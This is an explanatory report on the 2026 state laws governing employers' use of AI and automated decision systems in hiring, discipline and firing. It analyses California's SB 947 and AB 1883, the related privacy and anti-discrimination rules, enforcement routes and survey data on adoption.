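# State laws of 2026 on AI in hiring, management and firing

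## How employers use AI to manage people, and the law before 2026

In 2026 four US states passed laws on how employers may use artificial intelligence (AI) to hire, manage and fire people. California barred employers from firing or disciplining a worker based on an AI system's output alone. Illinois amended its human rights law so that an employer can be liable for a tool's discriminatory effects even if it intended no bias. Colorado replaced an earlier law against algorithmic bias with one based on notice of automated decisions. Connecticut also requires notice when technology makes or materially influences a decision about a job. Most of these duties start in 2027, so as of early December 2026 most employers are still preparing for them.

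### What the software does

The laws concern software that takes in data about a person and produces a short output, such as a score, rank or recommendation. California calls this an automated decision system (ADS). A manager may read the output and then make their own decision, or the output may take effect automatically without anyone reviewing it. The same product can often work either way, depending on how the employer sets it up.

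A résumé screener sorts applications before a recruiter opens them. Amazon tried to build one and gave it up in 2015. According to *SB 947*, the analysis of the California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), Amazon had trained the system on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and gave it up because it was excluding women from the pool of acceptable candidates. Other hiring products use tests. Harver, for example, gives applicants behavioral and personality assessments, ranks them by predicted fit and lets the employer set a cutoff score. Some tools score recorded video answers. The journalist Hilke Schellmann consistently got high scores from one hiring tool when she answered its prompt by reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

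Employers also use software to measure and direct people's work after hiring them. WorkTime tracks what office workers do on their computers and turns the record into productivity and distraction scores, which managers can display as a leaderboard. Scheduling software forecasts how busy a shop or hotel will be and assigns shifts to match. Other software manages tasks during a shift. Amadeus HoTSOS, for example, sends hotel housekeepers instructions in real time as guests check in or make requests, then reorders the tasks and moves them between staff as needs change during the day.

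Discipline often starts with an automated alert. Trackforce, a system for security guards, assigns patrols and alerts supervisors when a guard is late or departs from the plan. The supervisor then decides whether to act, but may not know how reliable the alert is. The committee cites a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to judge how safely its drivers drove. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and drivers wrongly lost their bonuses.

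"Deactivation", the removal of a worker's access, happens mostly in app-based work. A driver or courier for a company like Uber is usually an independent contractor, so the company cuts off their income by closing their account instead of firing them. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) says such platforms normalized, if not pioneered, the use of algorithms to hire, pay, discipline and fire. The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025) describes two couriers whom Uber flagged for fraud after what it called "a pattern of unusual behavior". Uber removed their access, but later reviewed the decision and found them eligible to return. The article says the system may have mistaken one customer's regular Dunkin' orders for collusion with the drivers. An Uber spokesperson said that a person always reviews certain kinds of cases, including those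 involving safety, but that some deactivations are still automated.

Uber says in *Fairness in the driver seat* that a person evaluates every appeal. Its *Colorado deactivation policy* (2026) says that drivers should be able to ask for a review when they lose access for more than seven days, except in the most serious cases. But if the first decision was automated, the human review happens after the worker has stopped earning.

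### How many employers use it

Published estimates of the share of US employers that use AI to manage people range from well under one in ten to nine in ten. Most of this variation comes from differences in what the surveys counted and whom they asked.

In December 2025, SHRM, the professional association for human resources (HR) staff, asked its research panel about AI in their own departments. *The State of AI in HR 2026* reports that 39% had AI in the HR function and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Much of the use was routine, such as parsing résumés and booking interviews. SHRM did not weight the answers to match US employers in general, and its report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

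Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, reported a higher figure in its *Annual Employer Survey Report*. It asked more than 300 executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals, "In which of the following areas of your organization is AI currently being used?", and 54% selected human resources. That answer covers both chatbots that draft job ads and systems that rank applicants. A law firm's survey also probably attracts companies large enough, or worried enough, to have employment lawyers.

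The Census Bureau has the best sample, and its estimate is much lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from about 117,000 businesses, a response rate of around 10%. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Among the firms that used AI, 41% used it in IT, the third most common function. HR was not in the top three, which puts a rough ceiling of 7 or 8% on the share of all US firms using AI in HR (0.41 × 0.18). Most US firms are very small, and many have no HR department.

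The high estimate, 90%, comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software for fifteen tasks, from allocating schedules to sanctioning poor performance. Nine in ten US managers said that their firm had at least one such tool, and more than three-quarters reported ten or more. The OECD attributes these high totals to its broad definition, which includes tools without AI and can include software that only tracks working time. So although the 90% is a fair measure of how widely US firms use software to manage people, it is a poor estimate of how many employers the new AI laws will cover.

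Surveys of workers measure only what the workers notice. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) collects the better ones. In a nationally representative sample of 1,273 workers in 2024, 34% said an automated system assigned their schedules and 32% said one assigned their tasks. A larger survey of 18,429 adults, by Gallup and several partners in early 2025, asked employees how often their employer or client used technology to monitor their work performance. About 42% reported at least a little monitoring. Another 17% were not sure, so they were in no position to dispute anything the technology recorded about them.

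There is little evidence on how often software makes the final decision with no human input, the question closest to California's ban. Unions and other supporters of the bill cited a 2025 survey by the website ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those let it decide alone. That would be about one manager in eight, but this is a single commercial survey and should not carry much weight. Davis (2024) complained in *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* that official US statistics largely missed the use of AI to manage workers. The newer surveys provide better data on hiring and scheduling, but none counts firings.

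### The law that the new rules build on

Employment in every U.S. state except Montana is "at will" by default, which means the employer may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, and need not explain why. However, an employer may not fire people because of their race or sex, for example, or in retaliation for reporting a safety hazard, and union contracts usually require just cause. Outside such exceptions, an employer may lawfully fire someone arbitrarily, including on the basis of a bad algorithm.

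Because at-will employment lets most private employers fire workers without giving a reason, a duty to check the evidence behind a firing, or to explain it in writing, is a significant change for them. California's new law covers only how an employer uses the software's output. It does not end at-will employment, so a manager who never consults the software can still fire a worker without giving a reason.

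The ban on discrimination is the biggest exception to at-will employment, and it covers two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected class, meaning a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent, only that a neutral practice has an unequal effect on a protected class and that the employer cannot justify the practice as related to the job. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs, which shut out Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that these requirements measured ability to do the work.

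Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a résumé screener passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of disparate impact. The employer can then defend the screener as job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicants can respond that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well.

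Software makes disparate impact claims more important. Amazon's system could exclude women without anyone at the company intending it, so a claim of intentional discrimination over such a tool would have little to support it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute, but the order gave states a reason to write the doctrine into their own law.

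Federal and state agencies share enforcement. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles discrimination, and a worker must normally file a charge there before suing under the main federal discrimination statute. The Department of Labor enforces wage and hour law. States have their own agencies. In California, the Civil Rights Department handles discrimination, the Labor Commissioner handles workplace standards, and the California Privacy Protection Agency handles personal data. Some statutes also contain a private right of action, which lets a worker sue without waiting for an agency to act. Without one, a worker's protection depends on an agency's budget and willingness to act. More than eight in ten respondents to Littler's employer survey expected state and local agencies to affect their workplace over the next twelve months.

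News reports often confuse bills, laws and duties already in force. California's two attempts to enact the same statute show the difference. The legislature passed the first bill, SB 7, in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The second, SB 947, passed the state Senate 29 to 9. Assembly committees were still amending it in late June 2026, so a description from that month may not match the law Newsom signed at the end of September.

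A signed law imposes no duties until its operative date, which is often January 1 of the following year and sometimes later. The legislature can delay or repeal the law before then. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024, with duties to begin in February 2026, but the legislature postponed the start and then repealed the law in 2026.

### Before 2026

Few rules dealt specifically with AI at work. New York City required bias audits of some hiring tools, Illinois had amended its human rights law in 2024 to cover employers' use of AI, and California had regulations on automated decisions from its civil rights and privacy agencies. Unions in several states proposed much broader bills in 2025, but *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) found that none had become law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an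 order against state AI laws. Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That slightly overstates the gap, since discrimination law already applied, but it is close to right for firing and discipline.

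The phrase "robo boss" comes from the campaign for two California bills, both known as the No Robo Bosses Act. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote them, said that SB 947 would keep businesses from being "operated by robo bosses". The phrase suggests that a machine is acting as the manager, which is a reasonable description of an automated deactivation. It fits less well when a program supplies a score and a busy manager signs off on it, and it doesn't cover job applicants, who don't yet have a boss. It also leaves out the people who bought the tool, chose what it would measure and set the cutoff. In the OECD survey, the most common concern among managers who use such software, cited by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision was wrong.

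Not every bad decision involves AI. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) reports that a Chicago-area driver lost her account and her income because a temporary license was mistakenly marked as fraudulent. Uber said AI did not make the error. If so, a law about automated decisions would not have helped her.

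## California's No Robo Bosses Act: what it requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026. Its duties begin on July 1, 2027, when California employers may no longer fire or discipline an employee based solely on the output of an automated decision system (ADS). An employer that relies mainly on the output must have a person check it and must notify the employee in writing. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other US state bans sole reliance on ADS output.

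### The software and the people it covers

The signed text of SB 947 defines an ADS as a computational process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics ...". A process counts only if it issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The legislature took this definition from an older statute, under which the state's technology department keeps an inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies.

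The words "data analytics" make the definition broad. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide for employers, points out that the definition is not limited to tools marketed as AI. A program that counts late arrivals and labels anyone with six of them "terminate" is probably covered, even though it contains no AI, because it turns data into a classification that a manager acts on. A general-purpose chatbot is probably covered too, if a manager gives it a worker's emails and asks whether to fire that worker.

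The act excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access management tools, calculators, databases and other compilations of data. A time clock's log is a compilation of data, so a manager who reads the log and personally counts the late arrivals is not using an ADS. An employer could stay outside the act by giving managers only raw records to judge for themselves. That would be slower, but it would return the decision to a person, as the bill's supporters wanted.

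The act applies to public and private employers of every size. An employer is anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through an agent. This includes labor contractors, cities, school districts and the California State University, but the University of California is covered only if its regents agree. If a warehouse's software scores a temp worker and the staffing agency then fires her, both companies may be her employer under the act, but the act has no rule for which of them must check the score and send the notice.

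An earlier version of the act covered independent contractors and "deactivation", but legislators removed both before passage. The final law therefore does not protect most drivers and couriers for companies like Uber, even though automated deactivation is among the clearest cases of software making the decision. A driver could still claim protection by proving that the company had misclassified them, since the act defines employing someone to include permitting them to work.

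### Uses that the act bans outright

Section 1522 begins with three bans that apply however much human review the employer adds.

An employer may not use an automated decision system (ADS) to violate labor, safety, employment or civil rights law, or to prevent compliance with it. Such conduct was already illegal, but the ban adds another enforcer and another penalty. The ban may also reach further than the rest of the act, because it does not mention firing or discipline. For example, an employer that violates California's discrimination statute by using a hiring tool might also violate the Labor Code. The employer could argue that using a system "to" violate the law requires intent, and a court would have to decide.

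An employer may not use an ADS to infer an employee's protected status, such as their race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. The inference is a violation even if nobody acts on it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described products that use personal information to predict, among other things, whether a worker is likely to become pregnant, and the ban would probably cover them. It could also apply to an employer that estimates its employees' race from their names to test a tool for bias. The employer's best defense would be that the test doesn't contribute to decisions about anyone, so it doesn't meet the definition of an ADS.

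Finally, an employer may not use an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". As an example of a tool in this area, the committee cites Perceptryx, which analyzes employee surveys and HR data to produce a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups or locations at high risk of union organizing. Tobey and colleagues call the ban unique and broadly worded. It does cover a broad range of rights, including any right under employment and labor law and possibly others.

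But the word "and" narrows the ban considerably, because it requires both a prediction and an adverse action. Suppose a retailer learns from such an index that one store is likely to unionize, and sends consultants there to argue against the union. It has made a prediction but has not clearly taken adverse action against any worker. If it fires the three employees whom the software ranked as most likely to organize, it has done both. The committee's June summary used the wording "predict or take", under which a prediction alone would have been a violation.

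### Checking the output

The rest of section 1522 concerns a "disciplinary or termination decision", and the act defines neither kind. A layoff looks like a termination, so the act probably covers a company's decision to lay people off based on their scores. It is less clear whether the van drivers who lost bonuses because a camera system misjudged them were disciplined. A shop assistant whose scheduling software gives her no shifts for six weeks has lost her income, but her employer can say that nobody fired her. These provisions do not cover ordinary decisions about pay, promotion, tasks and schedules.

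An employer may not rely solely on an ADS to make a covered decision. The act has no exception for systems with a good record or for employers that tell their workers about the system in advance.

If the employer primarily relies on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The act's examples are supervisor evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work product, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include relevant online customer reviews. CDF Labor Law tells employers that a manager will need to review these materials. That is sensible advice, but it overstates the duty, because the list only gives examples and the underlying data can be enough.

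This matters when the data are wrong. Suppose a scanner fails to record a third of the items a warehouse worker picks. Her low score will match the scanner's log, so a reviewer who compares them may honestly conclude that the log supports the score. The reviewer would find the fault only by checking something else, such as the number of finished orders, or by asking her. The act doesn't require either. Nor does it require the reviewer to have any training, to be independent of the manager who wants the firing, or to keep a record. In June the bill still called for an "independent investigation", which would have been harder to satisfy by rereading the log.

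If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision, even as a minor factor. An at-will employer can still fire the employee for a different lawful reason or without giving a reason. If anyone challenged the firing, the employer would have to show that the output had played no part.

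### What the employee learns

An employer that primarily relied on an ADS must give the employee a written "postuse notice" at the time it tells them of the decision. The notice must be a separate document in plain language, in the language that the employer normally uses with its employees. An email or a link is enough. It must contain:

- a statement that the employer primarily relied on an ADS to make the decision
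- a statement that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- contact details for a person who can tell the employee more about the decision and about their right to a description of their data
- a statement that the employer may not retaliate against the employee for using their rights under the act

The notice does not have to include the score, the reason for the firing, the name of the product or the evidence the reviewer used, so an employee could receive a compliant notice and still not know what they had supposedly done wrong. But the notice gives employees someone to ask, and it is more than most at-will employees get now.

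They can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the ADS used. The employer must remove personal information about customers and other employees. The bill's version history shows that an earlier version would have given workers a copy of the most recent 12 months of data. A copy is much easier to check than a description. An answer such as "We used your scan rates and break times from March to May" describes the data, but it is debatable whether that is meaningful enough without the actual figures. The act sets no deadline for the employer's answer and gives the employee, who has already lost the job by the time they ask, no right to correct the data or appeal the decision.

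### One warehouse firing, three ways

In a hypothetical warehouse, software scores each picker weekly on items scanned per hour and the length of the gaps between scans. The same picker loses her job in each of the following scenarios.

In the first version, her score falls below the cutoff for a third week, and the system emails her a termination letter and cancels her badge. No person reviews the decision. This is sole reliance, and it is illegal even if the score is accurate. The warehouse can't fix this with a postuse notice, because the notice has to state that a human reviewed the decision. An argument that a human was involved because a manager chose the cutoff seems weak, since the manager set that general rule months earlier and made no decision about her.

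In the second version, the system flags her and recommends termination, and a manager opens her file. The scanner log confirms the low rate, and two evaluations by her supervisor mention slow work, so the manager fires her. The warehouse relied primarily on the score but corroborated it, so the firing is lawful if she gets the notice and, on request, the description of her data. If the file instead shows that she spent those weeks training new hires, which the scanner recorded as idle time, the warehouse may not use the score.

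As the act is written, a token human reviewer helps an employer very little. If the manager had clicked "approve" without opening the file, the warehouse could say that it hadn't relied solely on the system, because a person made the final click. But it would still have violated the act by relying primarily on the system without any corroboration.

In the third version, a supervisor starts the case after the worker twice leaves pallets in front of a fire exit. HR interviews two coworkers, finds an earlier written warning, looks at her low productivity score and decides to fire her. The score was one input among several, so the warehouse probably did not rely primarily on it. If so, she has no right to corroboration, a notice or a description of her data, and she may never learn that HR looked at the score. The outright bans still apply, so the warehouse could not legally have used the system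 to guess whether she was about to file a safety complaint and fired her for that.

The difference between the second version and the third depends on the word "primarily", which the act does not define. Suppose HR gave the score 40% of the weight, the warning 30% and the interviews 30%. The score was the most important factor but carried less than half the weight. Yet if HR would have kept her with an average score, the score decided the matter whatever its weight. These tests lead to different results on the same facts, and few managers assign weights at all.

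In the second version, the manager read the log and the evaluations before deciding, so the warehouse could claim that it relied primarily on those and only incidentally on the score, and therefore owed the worker no notice. The more carefully an employer checked the output, the easier this claim would be to make. The legislature can hardly have meant that, because the employer has to report a successful check in the notice, and on this reading a good check would make the notice unnecessary. It makes more sense to ask what the employer was relying on before the check began, which in the second version was the flag.

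The act doesn't direct any agency to write regulations on when a firing relies primarily on an automated system, so the first answers will probably come from citations and court cases. A cautious employer would treat every firing that starts with an automated flag as relying primarily on the system.

### Who enforces it

The Labor Commissioner, who leads the state's Division of Labor Standards Enforcement, may investigate violations, order temporary relief, issue citations and file civil actions. Public prosecutors may also enforce the act. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 180* (2025) defines them to include the attorney general, district attorneys, city attorneys, county counsels and other local prosecutors. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 181*, they can bring civil or criminal cases over violations of the division of the Labor Code that contains SB 947, and the remedies they recover go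 first to workers.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A warehouse that fired 40 people in a year through the automatic process in the first version would face $20,000 in penalties, or $40,000 if a court also counted each missing notice. Either sum is small for a large company and may well be less than the cost of having someone review the cases properly.

Besides the penalty, the act lets the Labor Commissioner and prosecutors ask a court for other remedies, including an injunction, punitive damages and attorney's fees. An order to stop using the system would worry most employers more than the penalty would. This part of the act is poorly drafted. It lists punitive damages as if they were a kind of injunctive relief, and it mentions an "action for damages" without saying who may recover ordinary damages or how much. CDF Labor Law includes reinstatement among the remedies, but the act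 never mentions it, so the Labor Commissioner would have to find that power in the general enforcement procedures the act refers to.

The burden of proof favors workers more. Once someone shows that the employer used an ADS to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. Employers therefore bear much of the uncertainty about what "primarily" means. They also have a reason to document each review, although the act does not require it. In the third version of the warehouse case, HR would want its interview notes and the earlier warning dated and on file.

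Someone still has to show that the employer used an ADS. An employee who gets no notice cannot tell whether the software played no part, a minor part, or the main part at a company that ignored the law. The Labor Commissioner can find out by investigating, but usually needs a complaint to start.

The burden rule also appears to contain a drafting error. It applies once ADS use is shown in "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the surrounding provisions refer to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from the earlier bill. An employer could argue that the burden shifts when it suspends a worker but not when it fires one. A court would probably reject this argument, because the same sentence requires proof of compliance for a "disciplinary or termination decision". The legislature could remove the doubt by changing one word.

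An employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten or otherwise retaliate against an employee for using their rights under the act, complaining to the Labor Commissioner or cooperating with an investigation. This protection is most useful to employees who have received a warning or suspension and still work there, because they can request a description of their data without giving the employer a lawful reason to fire them.

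### Whether workers can sue

The act names only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers and gives workers no right to sue for damages. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, states that the bill "does not provide for a private right of action". An October 2, 2026 summary of the signed act on GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation, says that workers can bring civil actions for damages, which contradicts the statute printed on the same page.

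The confusion arose because an earlier version let workers sue for damages, and legislators struck that provision before the final votes. Before the bill passed, an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, said individual workers or their unions could enforce it, and similar summaries are still online. Removing the express right to sue also makes it hard to argue that the act contains an implied one.

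Workers may still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets an employee seek civil penalties that the state's labor agency could have collected, on behalf of themselves and other employees who suffered the same violation. PAGA applies to any provision of the Labor Code that carries such a penalty. SB 947 is in the Labor Code and carries a $500 civil penalty, and the Labor Commissioner, who is part of that agency, can issue citations for it. Nothing in SB 947 excludes PAGA. Based on the wording of the two statutes, a fired employee could probably sue for penalties if the employer relied solely on an automated system or did not conduct the required review. Employers will argue that the legislature deliberately removed private suits. No court has ruled on the question because SB 947's duties have not yet begun.

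*The Labor Code Private Attorneys General Act of 2004* (California Legislature, 2025) places serious limits on the PAGA route. PAGA bars suits over violations of most notice requirements, so an employee could not use it to challenge a missing postuse notice. Before suing, an employee must notify the labor agency and the employer, and cannot sue if the agency issues a citation for the same violation on the same facts. A court can grant an injunction against the employer. The state receives 65% of any penalties and the affected employees share the other 35%, which is $175 for one $500 violation.

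An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving the employee's notice would owe at most 15% of the penalty, or $75 in this example. If it took those steps within 60 days after the notice, the cap would be 30%, or $150. An employee who wins a PAGA case recovers attorney's fees, so a lawyer might take a case that covers several hundred firings. One person seeking lost wages would probably need a different claim.

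The burden of proof could also be a problem. SB 947 shifts it in actions "brought pursuant to this part", meaning the new part of the Labor Code that the act creates. PAGA is in a different part, so an employer could argue that a PAGA plaintiff must prove primary reliance, which would require evidence that only the employer holds.

### Union contracts, aircraft and defense

The act does not apply to people covered by a union contract that explicitly waives it in clear and unambiguous terms, sets out wages and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The act doesn't say how strong that protection must be. A union could negotiate better rules than the act's, such as a right to see the score and contest it before a firing. But a weak union might accept much less, and the act gives no clear standard for rejecting such a contract.

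The act also exempts some uses of an ADS in aerospace and defense work. An employer may use an ADS to the extent that a federal statute, regulation or binding contract requires it, or makes it reasonably necessary, in developing aircraft for the national airspace or products and services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. The exemption covers only those operations. For example, a missile manufacturer could use a monitoring system that its Pentagon contract requires, but would have to follow the act when it uses productivity scores to discipline cafeteria staff.

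The aviation exemption is narrower than McNerney's stated aim. McNerney told the committee that the purpose was to exempt systems with national security implications, and the committee gave the example of employment decisions about operating aircraft. The enacted text refers to the "development" of aircraft. An airline that uses software to discipline pilots or mechanics does not develop aircraft, so the exemption would not seem to cover it.

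Cities and counties remain free to pass ordinances that protect employees equally well or better.

### The rules that cover hiring

SB 947's provisions on sole reliance, human review and notice do not apply to hiring. If résumé-screening software rejects an applicant and no recruiter sees the application, the applicant must rely on two older sets of California rules, one on discrimination and one on personal data.

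The Civil Rights Council, part of the state's Civil Rights Department, issues the discrimination rules. They interpret the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which bars discrimination in hiring, firing and the terms of employment and generally applies to employers with at least five employees. The Council amended the rules to address automated systems, and the changes took effect on October 1, 2025, according to K&L Gates' *California Employment Law Update for 2026*. The rules cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a human make one, so they apply even when a recruiter is involved and whether or not the employer relies primarily on the tool.

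Under these regulations, an employer can be liable if its tool discriminates against applicants or employees because of a protected trait, including through an unjustified disparate impact. An employer using the résumé screener from the earlier example, which passed 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, would have to defend that result. Relevant evidence would include whether the employer had tested the tool for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the findings. The regulations do not require testing, but an employer that hasn't tested its tool has a weaker defense. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, so a rejected applicant can request it in a lawsuit. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent.

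The regulations protect people only from discrimination. If a screening tool rejects applicants at random, or because it misreads two-column résumés, it may harm every group equally and therefore be lawful.

The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which also covers the personal data of employees and job applicants. The CCPA generally applies to for-profit companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and to some smaller ones that trade in personal data or handle a lot of it. The agency's regulations "impose new requirements" on those companies' automated decisions, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *June 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill partly because these rules, then still forthcoming, "partially covered" the same ground, according to Mintz's *California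 Passes “No Robo Bosses” Act* (2025).

The agency finalized the ADMT rules in September 2025 and gave companies already using the technology for significant decisions until January 1, 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include hiring, promotion, pay, work assignments, suspension and termination. A covered company must tell people before it uses ADMT on them and explain on request how the technology reached its decision about them. It must also let them opt out, with exceptions. A company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to change the result. In hiring, it also doesn't have to offer one if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

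These rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves 300 automated rejections in ten minutes would struggle to meet that test. SB 947 has no equivalent standard for its reviewers, and the Labor Commissioner could reasonably use this one when deciding whether a review was real.

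The two laws overlap less than employers may fear. If a qualified manager properly reviews the flag on the warehouse picker, SB 947 applies and the privacy rules on ADMT do not. If the system fires her by itself, the privacy rules require a notice and an opt-out or appeal, but from July 2027 SB 947 forbids the firing. In the first six months of 2027, a large company can still automate a firing if it follows the privacy rules and breaks no other law.

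To reduce duplicate paperwork, SB 947 also exempts employers that follow its notice requirements from "substantially similar" notice provisions about employment decisions in other state laws. Companies subject to the CCPA must still comply with the privacy agency's rules on ADMT, so the exemption mainly helps small businesses, nonprofits and public employers. The exemption also does not cover quotas as the Labor Code defines them. Large warehouses have had to give workers a written description of their quotas since 2022, and the picker's employer would still owe her that description whether or not it ever used her score to fire her.

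## California's laws on AI surveillance and on layoffs caused by AI

Governor Newsom signed three narrower bills about technology at work on the same day as SB 947. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. AB 1331 restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms. SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff.

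None of the three sets its own starting date. California laws take effect by default on January 1 of the following year, as the law firm Wiley notes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so employers can expect to have to comply from January 1, 2027, six months before the duties in SB 947 begin.

### How software scores emotion

Emotion software for call centers analyzes recorded or live calls. It measures features such as pitch, volume, speaking speed and the length of pauses, and may also transcribe the words and look for phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that". A model trained on calls that people have labeled as, say, warm or irritated then scores the new call. The score may go to a supervisor, or the software may prompt the worker to change their tone during the call. Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, who wrote AB 1883, says in KALW's *New bill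 aims to regulate invasive technology* (2026) that these systems "send constant nudges to alter worker behavior" and give supervisors data for corrective measures.

The score is a guess about what someone feels, based on how they sound. A hoarse voice or an unfamiliar accent can change the sound without any change in the feeling. The people who labeled the training calls may also have disagreed about what warmth sounds like, and the model was trained on whatever labels they chose.

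In summer 2024, Kaiser Permanente, California's largest private employer, began testing an AI tool on nurses who give medical advice by phone. The tool assessed empathy and tone in the voices of both nurses and patients, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). One nurse said the AI "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". Debru Carthan, a Kaiser radiologist who sits on a union committee on AI, worried that the tool could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. Nurses petitioned for more transparency and a say in the project. The test ended in November 2024, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back.

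It is hard to tell how often the tool was wrong. Kaiser declined to answer questions about it, so the evidence comes from a few nurses, who spoke as their union was starting contract negotiations. Kaiser said any tools in its contact centers support quality assurance and have human oversight.

The nurses' other complaints show how scores can distort their work. One nurse wanted to comfort a woman who had just been diagnosed with terminal cancer, but held back because she feared that a longer call would hurt her monthly performance score. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance. A nurse who believes that it does would feel pressure to sound caring for her empathy score while hurrying the patient off the phone.

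Empathy scoring is also a commercial product. *Case Study*, a page by the software vendor NiCE, describes its use at Kaiser's Northern California pharmacy call center, which answers 2.3 million calls a year. The product analyzes sentiment in real time and scores empathy automatically.

### AB 1883: emotions and neural data

The signed text of *AB 1883* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from using AI workplace surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. A surveillance tool is any system that collects data on employees, including their communications and behavior, by means other than direct observation by a person, so a supervisor can still listen to a call and judge the employee's tone.

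The law's ban on predicting emotions covers more than biometric data. It would also apply to a program that reads employees' chat messages and labels some of them as angry or demoralized. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data.

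Neural data means information generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, such as brain waves recorded by a headband. The definition excludes anything inferred from nonneural information, so it would not cover a webcam program's estimates of attention from facial expressions.

The act does not define "emotional state", so it is unclear whether it covers some of the products it seems aimed at. A vendor could argue that an empathy score measures a skill, since a nurse can sound kind without feeling anything. NiCE's page already groups empathy with "soft skill" behaviors. The better reading is probably that a tool violates the act if it produces the score by classifying the speaker's emotion, whatever the vendor calls the score. A tool that only checks whether a nurse used a required phrase is easier to defend as legal. It is also unclear whether attentiveness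 counts as an emotional state, and drowsiness is probably not an emotion.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers tools that score only the customer's mood. The ban covers inferences about "an individual", which could include a customer, but the employer must be using the AI "on employees". If software detects that callers are angry and marks down the employee who answered them, she could argue that her employer was using it on her.

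The ban protects only employees. An employer can still use software that infers an applicant's enthusiasm from a video interview, subject to discrimination and privacy law. The ban doesn't protect independent contractors either, unless they can show that the company has misclassified them. It applies to public employers, including the University of California, which SB 947 covers only if its regents consent. The act has much the same exemption for aircraft development and defense work as SB 947.

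### The safety exception

AB 1883 does not prohibit an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". The act doesn't define safety or specify whose safety counts. It also doesn't require the employer to show that the tool works, that a less intrusive method would fail, or that managers use the results only for safety.

An earlier version of the bill allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool did not use AI to infer emotional state, among other things, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. The final text omits that limit, so an employer can claim the safety exception for the kind of tool the act otherwise bans. The committee called the practices the bill targeted "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable".

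The sentence containing the safety clause separately permits any tool that falls outside the ban, including ordinary safety cameras. The clause therefore adds something only if it also covers tools that infer emotions, although an employee could respond that the legislature only wanted to reassure employers about ordinary cameras. Tobey and colleagues also read the clause as an exception to the ban.

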